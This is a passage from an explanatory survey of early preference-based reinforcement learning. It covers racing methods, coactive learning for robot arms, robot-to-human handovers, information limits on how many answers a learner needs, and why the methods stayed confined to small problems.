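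At most about a fifth of the patients in this model survived, so at least 64% of the comparisons were between two deaths, which the rule leaves incomparable. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues changed the model so that more patients survived, the racing method and preference-based policy iteration had the highest survival rates. Yet they collected no more of Zhao and colleagues' reward than fixed or random doses did. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the reward does not capture the real objective. This result supports the argument against arbitrary numbers better than the earlier ones do, because here a policy could save more patients without earning more reward.

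### Why old answers say little about new policies

A race with seven policies has 21 pairs. If each policy runs 100 times and an expert compares the runs of every pair one to one, she has to answer 2,100 questions. The program in these experiments instead compared every run of one policy with every run of the other, for up to 210,000 comparisons. This takes little computation when a fixed rule supplies the answers, but no person could answer that many questions. CMA-ES then uses the results to generate seven new policies, but the old answers don't help to rank them, so the next race needs new comparisons.

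Methods that learn a utility function can use past comparisons to evaluate new policies. If APRIL has learned that spills are bad, it can give a lower score to any new policy that spills, however that policy works. Racing methods have no such function, so a comparison between two old policies doesn't predict how either would do against a new one.

Preference-based policy iteration can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, but only while the policy stays the same. If the robot hasn't yet learned to brake, speeding up usually ends in a spill, so the expert prefers slowing down. Once the policy has learned to brake, speeding up may be the better choice, and the old answer is misleading. The expert still judges spills and delays the same way, but the program never stored that judgement separately from the policy that produced the rollouts.

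Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a model on the expert's answers and using its predictions instead of asking her every question. Such a model could still leave some pairs unranked, but to evaluate new policies it would have to learn from trajectory features, as APRIL does.

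## Learning from people who correct or rank a robot arm's movements

Researchers working with physical robot arms and human teachers needed methods that could learn from a few dozen answers, so they returned to learning a utility function. Some also let people do more than choose between two movements. For example, if a robot arm is about to carry a cup over a laptop, a person can push the arm to one side.

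Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, built a system that learns from users' corrections to a robot's movements and tested it on a robot at a grocery checkout. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, added household tasks and a second robot. Users only have to improve a little on the movement the robot proposes, rather than demonstrate the best one.

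### Learning from small improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced the idea in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), with services such as web search in mind. Someone who clicks on the second and fourth results probably wanted those two at the top, although there may be better pages that she never saw. In a study of 16 students using Google, moving the clicked results to the top improved the ranking in about 60% of cases and made it worse in about 10%.

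In the version for robots, each round has three steps:

1. A planner generates candidate movements for the task, and the program ranks them by its current utility function.
2. The user accepts the top movement or provides a better one.
3. The program adjusts the weights of the utility function.

Users can provide a better movement by clicking on one further down the list. If the robot's arm can be made weightless, they can also correct one point along its path by moving the arm by hand. On other robots, they drag the point to a new position on a screen.

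The utility is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x, y), where y is a movement and x describes the situation, including the objects on the table. If the robot proposes y and the user improves it to ȳ, the new weights are

w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

The weights move towards the features of the improved movement and away from those of the proposed one. Wirth and colleagues write the rule with a step size multiplying the difference between the two sets of features, but Jain and colleagues leave the step size out. A constant step size would not matter here, because the weights start at zero and it would only scale them all equally.

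The carries from earlier sections illustrate the rule. Their features are time in tens of seconds and number of spills: A = (2, 1), B = (3, 0), C = (5, 0) and E = (1, 2). With the user's weights of (−1, −2), B has the highest utility at −3, followed by A at −4, and C and E at −5. Suppose she picks B whenever the robot proposes a different carry.

| Round | Weights before | Robot proposes | Change towards B | Weights after |
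|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | A (all tied) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | C | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | E (tied with A and B) | (2, −2) | (1, −3) |
| 4 | (1, −3) | C | (−2, 0) | (−1, −3) |

The robot now proposes B. It suggested C twice because each update uses only the latest correction, and the third correction undid what the robot had learned about time from the second. The support vector machine in PPL fits all the answers at once and would not have repeated the mistake. But the update here takes only one addition and one subtraction, however many corrections came before.

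### How much better a correction must be

A user who always makes tiny improvements will teach the robot slowly. Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the size of an improvement as a fraction α of the largest one possible. If U is the user's true utility and y* the best movement, the condition is

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α [U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ,

with α between 0 and 1. If the robot proposes C and the user picks A, for example, she gains 1 out of a possible 2, so α is 0.5. The number ξ is zero if she meets the condition and otherwise measures how far she falls short.

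She only has to meet the condition on average. Suppose the robot proposes A, and she picks B nine times out of ten but picks E by mistake the other time. Her average gain is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 out of a possible 1, which satisfies the condition with an α of 0.8 and a ξ of zero. The program doesn't need to know α.

The robot's regret in a round is the utility the user loses because it proposed y instead of y*. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret over T rounds is at most

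2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σₜ ξₜ,

where w* contains the user's weights and R is the length of the longest feature vector.

The proof tracks the product w*·w and the length of w. In each round, w*·w grows by the utility the user gained from her correction. In the example, her gains were 1, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 7, and (−1, −2)·(−1, −3) is also 7. The length of w is at most 2R√T after T rounds, because the robot always proposes the movement that its weights score highest, so a correction never pushes the weights further in the direction they already point. Since w*·w can't exceed the length of w* times the length of w, the gains add up to at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Each gain is at least α times that round's regret, minus ξ, so summing over the rounds and dividing by αT gives the bound.

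The first term shrinks with more rounds, but halving α quadruples the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee. If a user's corrections repeatedly fall short of the condition, the second term doesn't shrink, and the robot may never learn what she wants. The bound is also loose. In the example, R is 5 and α is 1, so it guarantees an average regret of at most 1 only after 500 rounds. The actual regret reached a total of 7 and then stopped growing, so the average was below 1 by the eighth round. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their counterexample is a series of situations that share no features, so a correction in one doesn't help in any other.

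The proof also has a gap when users move the arm by hand. It requires the robot's proposal to score at least as high under the current weights as the user's improvement. This is always true when the user clicks on a movement in the ranked list, but correcting a point along the path may create a movement that the planner never generated and that the program would have ranked first. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover such corrections, though they are presumably just as useful to the robot.

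### Features for cups, laptops and knives

Jain and colleagues designed features for preferences that can't be measured by time or spills, such as keeping the cup away from a laptop. They described each object by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic, so a laptop is fragile and electronic.

For each pair of properties, one for the object in the robot's hand and one for an object nearby, the utility has four weights. Three apply to the distances between the objects in each of three directions, and the fourth applies to whether the nearby object is directly underneath. Six properties make 36 pairs and 144 weights. When a user moves a cup of water away from a laptop, the correction changes the weights for liquids near electronic things, so the robot will also be more careful with a bowl of soup near a phone.

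Another 75 features describe the movement itself:

- 27 record the positions of the robot's elbow and wrist, because people dislike contorted arms.
- 28 record how far the object tilts and how much it shakes. The program breaks the movement down into slow and fast oscillations to tell a smooth carry from a jerky one.
- 20 record the distances to the table, to other surfaces and to the goal.

The method calculates most of these features separately for the beginning, middle and end of the movement, because a robot may need to be more careful as it puts something down. In the checkout tests, the features for tilting and shaking alone did nearly as well as the full set, scoring 0.86 against 0.89 on the scale explained below.

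The candidate movements come from a rapidly-exploring random tree, a standard planner that grows branches of short, collision-free movements from the starting position until one reaches the goal. It tends to produce many similar movements, so Jain and colleagues added imaginary obstacles to force it onto other routes. The program needs to be told where every object is to plan the movements, and what each object is to compute the features. Jain and colleagues supplied this information instead of having the robot recognise the objects with its cameras.

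### Checkout and household tasks

The tests covered 16 checkout tasks for the Baxter robot and 35 household tasks for the PR2. Both robots have two arms with seven joints each. Some tasks, such as pouring water or putting a pen in a holder, depended mainly on the object in the robot's hand. In others, the robot had to keep water away from a laptop or a knife away from a person.

Experts rated 1,300 checkout movements and 2,100 household movements from 1 to 5. These ratings were used only to evaluate the learners' rankings. The score in the table is the rating of the movement a learner ranked first, divided by the best rating available, so a perfect choice scores 1. Scores are averaged over the first 20 rounds of feedback, and the learners started each task without any training.

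| Method | Household | Checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Coactive learning | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The hand-written preferences included rules such as keeping a glass upright. They scored 0.77 in checkout tasks where other objects mattered, but only 0.33 when a person was nearby. Coactive learning scored 0.90 in both cases. Maximum margin planning, a method for learning from demonstrations, treats each correction as the best possible movement, so it collects contradictory examples as a user gradually improves the robot's proposals.

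The published algorithm uses one pair of trajectories per round, so 20 rounds provide 20 comparisons. Wirth and colleagues call the number of preferences in these tests unclear because they assume that the program extracts every pair from the user's new ranking.

A robot trained on similar tasks ranked movements better at the start of a new task than an untrained robot did, even when both the object and its surroundings had changed. The untrained robot caught up once it had enough feedback on the new task.

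### Five minutes per task

In the user study, five undergraduates who were not involved in the research taught Baxter ten checkout tasks each. They watched the proposed movements in a simulator, made some of their corrections on the real arm, and stopped when they were satisfied with the top-ranked movement. On average, each task took about three clicks in the ranked list, two corrections of the arm and 5.5 minutes. The slowest user needed 7.8 minutes. The users relied more on moving the arm when the task was difficult.

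Two more students taught the PR2 the household tasks and needed a similar number of corrections, but Jain and colleagues don't report their times. Both students already knew the software. They had to correct the arm on a screen, which they found harder than moving a real one.

The users then rated the results from 1 to 5. On average, Baxter's users gave 3.8 to the movements they had taught and 3.6 to those others had taught. Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6, but this figure ignores which set each user preferred, and two of the five preferred the movements others had taught. The study therefore shows that untrained users can teach a robot arm to move in ways people find acceptable, but not that the robot learned their individual tastes. One user rated her own results only 3.0, although she had supposedly continued until she was satisfied.

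### Utilities that aren't weighted sums

A weighted sum can't represent every preference. The expert mentioned earlier, for example, would accept one spill to save 30 seconds but not two spills to save a minute. In 2014, Gritsenko and Berenson learned a more flexible utility. According to Wirth and colleagues, their method fits a decision tree to a ranking of movements. The tree splits the movements by their features, so it can give those with two spills their own value. A planner then searches for movements with a high value.

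One version of the tree predicts numbers and is fitted to match the differences in rank, which assumes that neighbouring ranks are equally far apart. For an expert with weights of (−1, −50), carry B has a utility of −3, C of −5 and A of −52, but the ranks 1, 2 and 3 place C exactly halfway between the others. A second version treats the ranks as separate classes, which avoids this assumption but ignores how far apart two ranks are. Predicting rank 9 for the best movement then counts as no worse a mistake than predicting rank 2. Gritsenko and Berenson's program also worked with one fixed set of answers and didn't choose further questions.

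### Handing over a bottle

Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, taught a robot arm to hand a water bottle to someone who might be standing still or running past. They first presented the work in 2015. Nobody knows which measurements make a handover feel natural, but the person taking the bottle can easily say whether it felt natural.

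The arm had seven joints and a hand with three fingers. Kupcsik and colleagues wrote its controller and left only seven numbers for the robot to learn. Four set how stiffly the arm resisted being pushed or turned, one set how much of the bottle's weight the person had to support before the fingers opened, and two set the distances at which the arm started and stopped using a camera to follow the person's hand. The starting values already kept the robot from dropping the bottle. The best values may depend on how fast the person's hand is moving, so the program also learned how to adjust each number to that speed.

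After each handover, the person rated it from 1 to 10 or compared it with another. The program estimated a utility from these answers with a Gaussian process, a model that assumes similar settings have similar utilities. Suppose one handover was 2 points better than average. For a new setting whose utility has a correlation of 0.8 with that handover's, the model predicts 1.6 points above average. If the correlation is only 0.1, it predicts 0.2 points above average, and the prediction is very uncertain. No one has to choose features or the shape of the utility function in advance.

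The program used the normal noise model for comparisons and assumed that errors in ratings are also normally distributed. People mostly gave ratings when a handover was very good or very bad. However, the experiments always allowed both kinds of feedback, so they can't show that the mixture works better than either alone, as Wirth and colleagues suggest.

The receiving hand could also move at different speeds in consecutive handovers, so a person might compare a bottle passed to a slow hand with one passed to a fast hand. This seems to be another exception to the survey's claim about starting states. The utility includes the hand's speed, and the method assumes that people judge the result, not how well the robot handled that speed.

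To improve the policy, the program generated many artificial settings, scored them with the learned utility and shifted its choices towards the best ones. A limit on the size of each shift kept these choices close to settings that people had already judged. The arm didn't have to move during this step.

### Eighty handovers or eighty updates?

Kupcsik and colleagues repeated the whole learning process five times. The average utility of a handover rose from 6.8 to about 8. According to Wirth and colleagues, the utility levelled off after 80 policy updates, and the number of comparisons is unclear.

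The figure of 80 probably refers to handovers, because Kupcsik and colleagues plotted performance against the number of handovers. The first update came after 40 handovers and another followed after every 10 more. On that schedule, the robot would have made five updates by the 80th handover, and 80 updates would have taken 830 handovers in each of the five trials. The paper doesn't say how many answers were ratings, so the number of comparisons is unknown.

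The rise from 6.8 to 8 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the program estimated both scores from people's answers during training, and nobody compared the first and last versions without knowing which was which. Physical measurements provide some independent support. When the person was standing still, good handovers took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and people disliked those in which the robot held on for one or two seconds. With a fast-moving hand, the preferred settings reduced the force on the person.

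The robot learned that people preferred a firmer grip on the bottle at higher speeds, though a designer might expect a runner to want it released quickly. Kupcsik and colleagues suspect that a firm grip makes up for the arm's less accurate position.

### Teaching robots that can already do the task

Akrour and colleagues also tested real e-puck and Nao robots, but with at most 20 states. The arms in this section faced much harder physical tasks and still needed only five corrections or about 80 handovers. They learned quickly because they could already perform their tasks. Every movement that Jain and colleagues' planner proposed reached the goal without a collision, and Kupcsik and colleagues' first controller already handed over the bottle. People taught these robots which of several workable movements they preferred, whereas the simulated expert in PPL had to guide a robot that couldn't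 yet find its way through a maze.

Jain and colleagues' utility scores properties of a movement, so the robot can use it with new objects and even with a different planner. Kupcsik and colleagues' utility would be useless with a new controller, because it scores the settings of one controller for one bottle. Learning a utility from a policy's parameters had failed in PPL's maze, but it works for the handover because the seven parameters have a physical meaning and a slightly stiffer arm behaves almost the same. Wirth and colleagues doubt that a Gaussian process would work with many more parameters, since it would need far more handovers to cover the possible settings.

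In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) later took the robot's handover movement from 1,000 recorded handovers between people and used preference learning to improve it. In their user studies, a robot that adjusted to a moving person was faster and more comfortable to deal with than one that assumed the person was standing still.

Both early methods allow for users' mistakes, but neither group reports how often users contradicted themselves. Their results therefore can't show whether any of the noise models describes the errors people make when they judge a robot arm's movements.

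## Why the methods stayed with small problems

Unlike the methods for robot arms that could already do their tasks, most early methods had to learn the behaviour itself, and they succeeded only in tasks with a handful of inputs. The table shows one task for each main system, the one with the largest policy where possible.

| System and task | State inputs | Policy parameters | Utility features | Who answered | Answers | What else it used |
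|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL, maze | 8 sensor readings | 121 | Clusters, added during learning | A program | Rankings of 39 policies | More than 2,500 simulated runs |
| APRIL, cancer treatment | 2 numbers | 397 | Clusters, number not reported | A program | About 15 | Simulator, 11 runs per candidate |
| Wilson and colleagues, bicycle | 4 numbers | 100 | None | A program | About 20 | Simulator that can start in any state |
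| Fürnkranz and colleagues, cancer treatment | 2 numbers | 6 classifiers | None | A fixed rule | 60 per sampled state | Simulator that can start in any state |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, cancer treatment | 2 numbers | 2 | None | A fixed rule | Up to 210,000 per race | Simulator |
| Akrour and colleagues, e-puck | 16 states | One of 5 moves per state | 16 | A person | About 5 | Real robot |
| Programming by Feedback, bicycle | 4 numbers | 210 | About 20 | A program | 15 | Simulator |
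| Jain and colleagues, checkout | Arm joints and object positions | None | 219 | Students | About 5 corrections per task | Planner with a known model |
| Kupcsik and colleagues, handover | Speed of the person's hand | 7 | None designed | The person taking the bottle | About 80 handovers, comparisons not reported | Hand-written controller |

The figure of 20 answers for Wilson's bicycle comes from Akrour and colleagues, who cite it for comparison with their own 15.

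"Low-dimensional" can refer to the state, the policy or the utility, and a task can be small in one of these and large in another. APRIL's cancer policy had 397 parameters, but it only mapped tumour size and toxicity to a dose. With ten levels for each input, a table of that policy would have 100 entries, while a table covering PPL's eight sensors would have 100 million.

In most of these tasks, the learner received very little sensory information. The e-puck's camera supplied 2,028 pixels, but the researchers reduced each image to one of 16 states before learning began. The checkout robot had a large utility function and a complicated arm, but a planner handled the arm's motion.

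### How much an answer can settle

Suppose a utility has d weights. Only their ratios affect behaviour, so the program can fix one weight and look for the other d − 1. To place each of these in one of ten equally likely intervals, it has to distinguish 10^(d−1) cases. A series of n yes-or-no answers can turn out in at most 2ⁿ ways, so the program needs

2ⁿ ≥ 10^(d−1), or n ≥ (d − 1) log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3(d − 1).

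By this count, the two weights in the cup example need 4 answers, ten weights need 30, and a thousand need about 3,300. The checkout robot's 219 weights would need about 725. Its users gave about five corrections per task. Moving an arm by hand conveys more than one bit, but five corrections can't have determined most of the weights.

The formula gives a minimum, which the program reaches only if every answer carries a full bit. For that, both answers must be equally likely beforehand. If the program expects one answer with probability p, it will learn on average

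H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 0.47 when p is 0.9. Mistakes raise the minimum further. If the expert gets one answer in ten wrong whatever the question, each answer carries at most 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, and the minimum for ten weights rises from 30 answers to 57.

A small number of answers is also easy to fit. Each answer concerns the difference between two lists of features. If there are fewer answers than features, and no difference is a linear combination of the others, every possible pattern of answers has some set of weights that fits it perfectly. APRIL could therefore fit 15 random answers as well as 15 careful judgements, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned the expert's preferences.

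The support vector machine in PPL and APRIL picks the smallest weights that fit the expert's answers, and these are always a weighted sum of the differences the expert has judged. Fifteen answers can therefore shape the utility in at most 15 directions, and it stays flat in all the others. If the cup robot also measured noise, but the two carries in every comparison were equally loud, the noise weight would remain at 0 and noise would not lower a carry's score.

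### Why a good policy needs fewer answers

Researchers reasonably objected to this count because the program doesn't need to know the whole utility. Akrour and colleagues distinguish their goal from learning a person's true preferences, because they want only the behaviour she likes best. They had already called an accurate utility merely a means to a competent policy. Their experiments support this argument. The next table compares the minimum from the formula with the number of answers their programs used.

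| Task | Weights in the utility | Minimum to fix every weight to one part in ten | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 9 | 27 | 2 |
| e-puck | 16 | 50 | About 5 |
| Bicycle | About 20 | About 64 | 15 |
| Grid | 25 | 80 | About 30 |

The saving is large in all four tasks, though it shrinks as the number of weights grows. Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, and the grid was also difficult because its features didn't record which cells were neighbours.

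A different count shows how far the reply goes. Suppose that any one policy would satisfy at most a fraction q of all the experts who might be answering. After n answers, the program can end up with at most 2ⁿ different policies, which together satisfy at most a fraction 2ⁿq of the experts. To satisfy all of them, it needs

n ≥ log₂(1/q).

Almost everyone who wants a bicycle to stay upright will accept the same policy, so a few answers may be enough. But if experts are evenly split on each of 20 independent matters, such as which side of a chair a robot arm should pass on, any one policy satisfies only about one expert in a million. The program then needs at least 20 answers to find a policy that suits a particular expert, and at least 1,000 if there are 1,000 such matters.

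Counting the weights overstates how many answers the program needs, because it can leave many of the weights imprecise. It still needs more answers when experts differ on more things. The early tests mostly avoided this need by using tasks with one obvious aim, such as reaching the top of a hill or staying upright.

### Features by hand or by clustering

A designer can reduce the number of answers needed by choosing a few good features. The pole-balancing test in Programming by Feedback used nine, each a bell-shaped function centred on one combination of the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each feature measured how much the pole stayed near its combination, with later steps counting for less.

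The number of such features grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three positions along each input give nine features for two inputs, 81 for four and 6,561 for eight. By the earlier formula, determining 6,561 weights would take almost 22,000 answers. A designer can avoid this only by knowing in advance which combinations matter. Wirth and colleagues write that defining a suitable small set of features takes expert knowledge, "if possible at all", and that many tasks need a large set to get an acceptable policy.

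PPL and APRIL avoided hand-made features by clustering the robot's sensor readings and motor commands. If these are numbers between 0 and 1 and the threshold ε for starting a new cluster is 0.45, each number can contribute up to three distinct levels, so k numbers allow up to 3ᵏ clusters. A robot with eight sensors and two motors could have up to 59,049 clusters.

A robot visits only some of these, so clustering is workable at this size. But for the 2,028 pixels of the e-puck's camera, the maximum has 968 digits. Two images of the same scene would fall into different clusters if a shadow changed a single pixel by more than ε. Nearly every image would then form its own cluster, two runs would share almost no clusters, and a utility learned from one run would give the other a score near zero. A larger ε would merge such images, but also scenes that the expert wants the robot to tell apart.

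Akrour and colleagues admitted that the clusters might be too crude to describe a flexible policy, and suggested reducing the sensor data before clustering it. The e-puck's 16 states were such a reduction, but the researchers had designed it themselves for one task.

Akrour and colleagues also attribute their advantage over Wilson's method on the bicycle task to having fewer weights. Wilson's policy had 100 weights, 20 for each of five actions, while the utility in Programming by Feedback needed only a fifth as many. Yet the number of answers fell only from about 20 to 15, which suggests that the difficulty of the task mattered more than the number of weights.

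### Keeping track of the possible utilities

To choose a good question, the program must track which utilities remain plausible. If every answer provides a full bit of information, about one in 33,000 sets of weights remains plausible after 15 answers, and about one in a billion after 30.

In the e-puck experiment, the program drew 50,000 sets of weights. If every answer were correct and ruled out half of the remaining sets, about 1,560 would be left after five answers, which is enough, but only one or two after 15. A noise model slows this decline because a contradicted set keeps some probability, but a fixed sample still runs out of likely sets. The program can search near the remaining sets for others that fit when the utility has few weights, but with hundreds of weights there are far more directions to search.

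Wilson's program avoided part of the problem by using Hybrid Monte Carlo, which moves towards probable policies instead of waiting for a random draw to hit one. But when it chose questions by expected belief change, it still estimated some constants from random draws from the prior. Even at only 0.3 bits per answer, 50 answers would provide 15 bits, and few draws from the prior would land among the remaining policies. Wirth and colleagues describe the sampling in Programming by Feedback as a computationally demanding approximation.

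APRIL used the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region of remaining weights, rather than sampling weights to estimate their average. In many dimensions, such a ball fills very little of the region. The largest circle in a square covers 79% of it, but the largest ball in a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25%, and in 100 dimensions practically none. The ball's centre is still the cube's average point because a cube is symmetrical, but the expert's answers cut out an irregular region, where the ball's centre can be far from the average.

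Akrour and colleagues tested how much this matters in 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions, repeating each test 101 times. They drew hidden weights at random, along with 1,000 points that stood for trajectories. In each round, a rule picked one point, and a simulated expert compared it with the best so far. The score was the hidden utility of the best point. They compared four rules:

- APRIL's approximation of expected utility of selection.
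- An estimate of the same quantity from 10,000 sampled weights.
- A random choice.
- The point with the largest single feature among those not yet tried.

APRIL's approximation worked well and got worse only gradually as dimensions were added. But the estimate from samples also got worse, because 10,000 samples cover 100 dimensions much more thinly than they cover 10. So although the two rules stayed close together in 100 dimensions, both may have been far from the exact value.

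One simple rule, choosing the point with the largest single feature, did surprisingly well in the first few rounds, especially with few dimensions. A point dominated by one feature mostly tests that feature's weight, which is presumably a faster way to start with 10 weights than with 100. Random choice caught up with the other rules as the number of dimensions grew. A few dozen answers provide little information about 100 weights, so the program has little basis for preferring one question to another.

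The test also leaves out the mistakes a human expert would make. Its simulated expert could always tell which of two points was better. With points drawn in this way, the typical difference in utility between two of them is about a tenth as large in 100 dimensions as in 10. Under a noise model with a fixed scale, smaller differences lead to more mistakes, so a person's answers would become less reliable as the program needed more of them. The test stopped at 100 dimensions, and nobody can tell how accurate the approximation was in the two APRIL tasks without knowing the number of clusters in them.

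Comparisons have one computational advantage over demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is intractable in high dimensions because it has to solve a decision process for every reward it samples. To check weights w against a comparison of two recorded trajectories, a program only has to calculate w·(ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)), where ψ(τ) is the feature vector of trajectory τ.

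Computing time doesn't seem to have been the obstacle at the sizes the researchers tried. Akrour and colleagues report less than a minute per run on an ordinary processor for every task except the Nao robot's, which took ten minutes. These runs involved inference over only 9 to 25 weights, so they give little evidence of how long it would take with thousands.

### The runs nobody watched

Even with a perfect utility, the program still has to find a policy. Policy search tries random changes to the policy's parameters. With d parameters, the component of a random change in the most useful direction is typically about 1/√d of the change's length. That is a tenth with 100 parameters and a hundredth with 10,000, so the search makes less progress per run as the number of parameters grows. APRIL worked with 397 parameters, probably because many settings of its network produced nearly the same map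 from tumour size and toxicity to dose.

These runs take much longer on a robot than in a simulator. PPL needed more than 2,500 runs of up to 2,000 steps to solve the maze. If a real robot took ten steps a second, full-length runs would take almost six days without a break, while the expert would need just over two hours to watch the 39 policies she was shown.

Each method avoided this problem in a different way, and each workaround restricted the tasks the method could handle. In the overview by Wirth and colleagues, all 13 lines of work up to 2015 have at least one special requirement. Some need a known transition model or a simulator that can start in any state. Others need recorded moves, a small set of states or actions, or a policy already reduced to suitable parameters. The only two entries without such a requirement date from 2016 and 2017.

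A planner with a known model can search without moving the robot, but it can also exploit the model's errors. If the model slightly underestimates how far a full cup sloshes, the plan with the highest utility may rely on this error and cause a spill when the real robot carries it out. Wirth and colleagues warn that such plans may not be feasible.

Learning a model from experience works when there are few states. Akrour and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities for both the grid and the Nao robot from 1,000 random moves. With the grid's 25 cells and five actions, that is an average of eight tries for each action in each cell, and with the Nao's 13 states and three actions it is about 26 for each action in each state. An arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million states, even without counting its speed or the objects around it, which is far too many for a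 table of transitions.

The remaining possibility is to use each run more than once. Policy search can't easily do this, because it records only the score of a whole run, and the score of one policy doesn't apply to another. Algorithms that learn the value of individual states can use any recorded step, whichever policy produced it. According to Wirth and colleagues, most methods that worked without a model couldn't reuse runs. Wilson's program discarded every run it didn't show the expert.

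Programming by Feedback could learn from a fixed collection of steps, such as the 33,000 it used for the pole, but the collection must already contain the situations that matter. Random moves will tip a pole into most of its possible positions, but they won't carry a cup across a room. Wirth and colleagues consider that requirement unrealistic in many settings.

Reuse also failed on the bicycle task, and Akrour and colleagues blame how the standard algorithm estimates values. It keeps the average squared error small, but the policy's quality depends on the largest error, so a single bad estimate when the bicycle is close to falling can make it fall.

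The timing of questions also affects the number of runs. Programming by Feedback finished its search before asking each question. Early in learning, when the utility is mostly wrong, much of that search is wasted on behaviour that one more answer would have ruled out. PPL and APRIL reduced the waste by stopping each search after a set number of rounds, but both still had to make new runs for every question.

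Much of the early work focused on choosing good questions, which seems to be one of the parts that scales worst. Wirth and colleagues write that deliberately searching where the program is uncertain usually works better in low-dimensional policy spaces but doesn't scale well. Wirth gives this as his reason for using undirected exploration, which adds some randomness to the policy, in his own methods.

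### What simulated experts leave out

Simulated experts made careful experiments possible. The 101 repetitions of APRIL's Mountain Car test required about 1,500 answers for one curve. A program can supply that many, and it gives the same answers when another group repeats the experiment. The researchers also knew the right answer to each question, which is rarely possible with a person. But a method that works with a simulated expert can still fail with people.

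One reason is that most simulated experts answered every question correctly, or made mistakes according to the same formula the learner assumed. A person who gets one answer in ten wrong has a 21% chance of answering 15 questions in a row correctly. In APRIL, a wrong answer replaces the best trajectory with a worse one, which new trajectories then only have to beat. Tests without errors can't show how long the program would take to recover. Wirth, who worked with human annotations of chess games, calls noise the most substantial problem with human preferences.

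The simulated expert can also detect smaller differences than a person can. In the bicycle test, the true utility depended on the squared lean angle, averaged over as many as 30,000 steps. A program can use this measure to rank two upright rides whose average lean differs by a fraction of a degree, while a person would see only that neither bicycle fell over. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that APRIL's long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, but the trajectories in their own tests were also long.

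Simulated answers also take no human time, so a method that asks for thousands can look practical. Racing policies against one another is the extreme case, but even a small number of answers can be misleading, because results were reported in answers and not in the time an expert would spend watching. Akrour and colleagues report that their program balanced the pole after two answers, compared with about 15 for Wilson's. Wilson's 15 questions, each with two snippets of 20 steps, require watching 600 steps. The two answers in Programming by Feedback require watching three runs of up to 3,000 steps each, or as many as 9,000 steps. For the bicycle, a single complete ride has more steps than all the snippets in 20 of Wilson's questions combined.

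Of the two pole tests, only Wilson's also required the program to keep the cart near the middle of its track, and it used four state variables instead of two. The field had no shared benchmark, and groups that used the same task often changed it. APRIL's cancer test, for example, lasted twice as long as Fürnkranz's and allowed any dose instead of a choice of four. Other groups added noise or removed the rule that ends a run. Wirth and colleagues conclude that a satisfactory comparison of the algorithms was not possible. A method that needed fewer answers because its version of a task was easier could therefore be mistaken for one that would require less work from a person.

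No one in this period fully compared the rules for choosing questions. Wilson and colleagues tested only their own two rules against random questions. Akrour and colleagues did not test APRIL with random questions or with PPL's diversity bonus in the Mountain Car and cancer tests, so those results can't show how much the selection rule contributed. This gap matters more with people, because a rule could beat random questions with a simulated expert by asking about trajectories that a person can't tell apart, and then do worse than random questions with a real user.

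### A few dozen answers from one person

The problems stayed small partly because researchers chose to limit the demands on human experts. Akrour and colleagues wanted "direct and frugal interaction" with a single expert, and their stated aim for APRIL was to keep her burden reasonable. At one minute per answer, 30 answers take half an hour, while the 3,300 needed to determine a thousand weights would take 55 hours. A researcher who plans for half an hour of answers will naturally look for a utility with few weights and a task with a clear aim. The work succeeded by that standard, since Programming by Feedback taught the Nao robot simple postures in minutes.

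The restriction to small tasks was less deliberate. Akrour and colleagues planned to try APRIL on large-scale robotic problems, where good rewards are hard to design. After the Nao robot had learned its postures, they wanted to test whether it could learn to grasp a soft plastic glass, using its camera and the user's answers to make up for its lack of touch sensors. They expected this to challenge the user too.

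Larger tasks remained out of reach for reasons other than the limit of 30 answers. That limit restricts what the program can learn about the expert's wishes, but the robot can still practise on its own and learn from camera images that nobody has judged. The early methods did little of this, because they had no good way to learn features from unjudged experience and usually threw away the runs they had made.

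## What later methods changed to reach larger problems

The two methods that Wirth and colleagues list as having no special requirement, from 2016 and 2017, approached larger problems differently. One improved how the program learns its policy but still used only a few dozen answers. The other combined hundreds or thousands of answers with neural networks and much stronger reinforcement learning. Comparing them helps show which early limits mattered most.

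### Reusing every run

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn from comparisons without knowing or estimating the transition probabilities. Their program repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the utility function from all the answers so far.
2. Improve the policy.
3. Run the new policy ten times.
4. Ask the expert to compare the run with the highest estimated utility with the best run so far.

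The utility is a weighted sum of bell-shaped features, like those in Programming by Feedback's pole test. But the program centres its features on states the robot has visited instead of spreading them over every combination of inputs. The designer still chooses the number and width of the features for each task.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann tried two ways of finding the weights. The first draws 100,000 samples from a posterior and takes 80 to 150 seconds. The second, a linear programme, takes less than a tenth of a second. It maximises the sum of the margins, counting negative margins double, and keeps every weight between −1 and 1.

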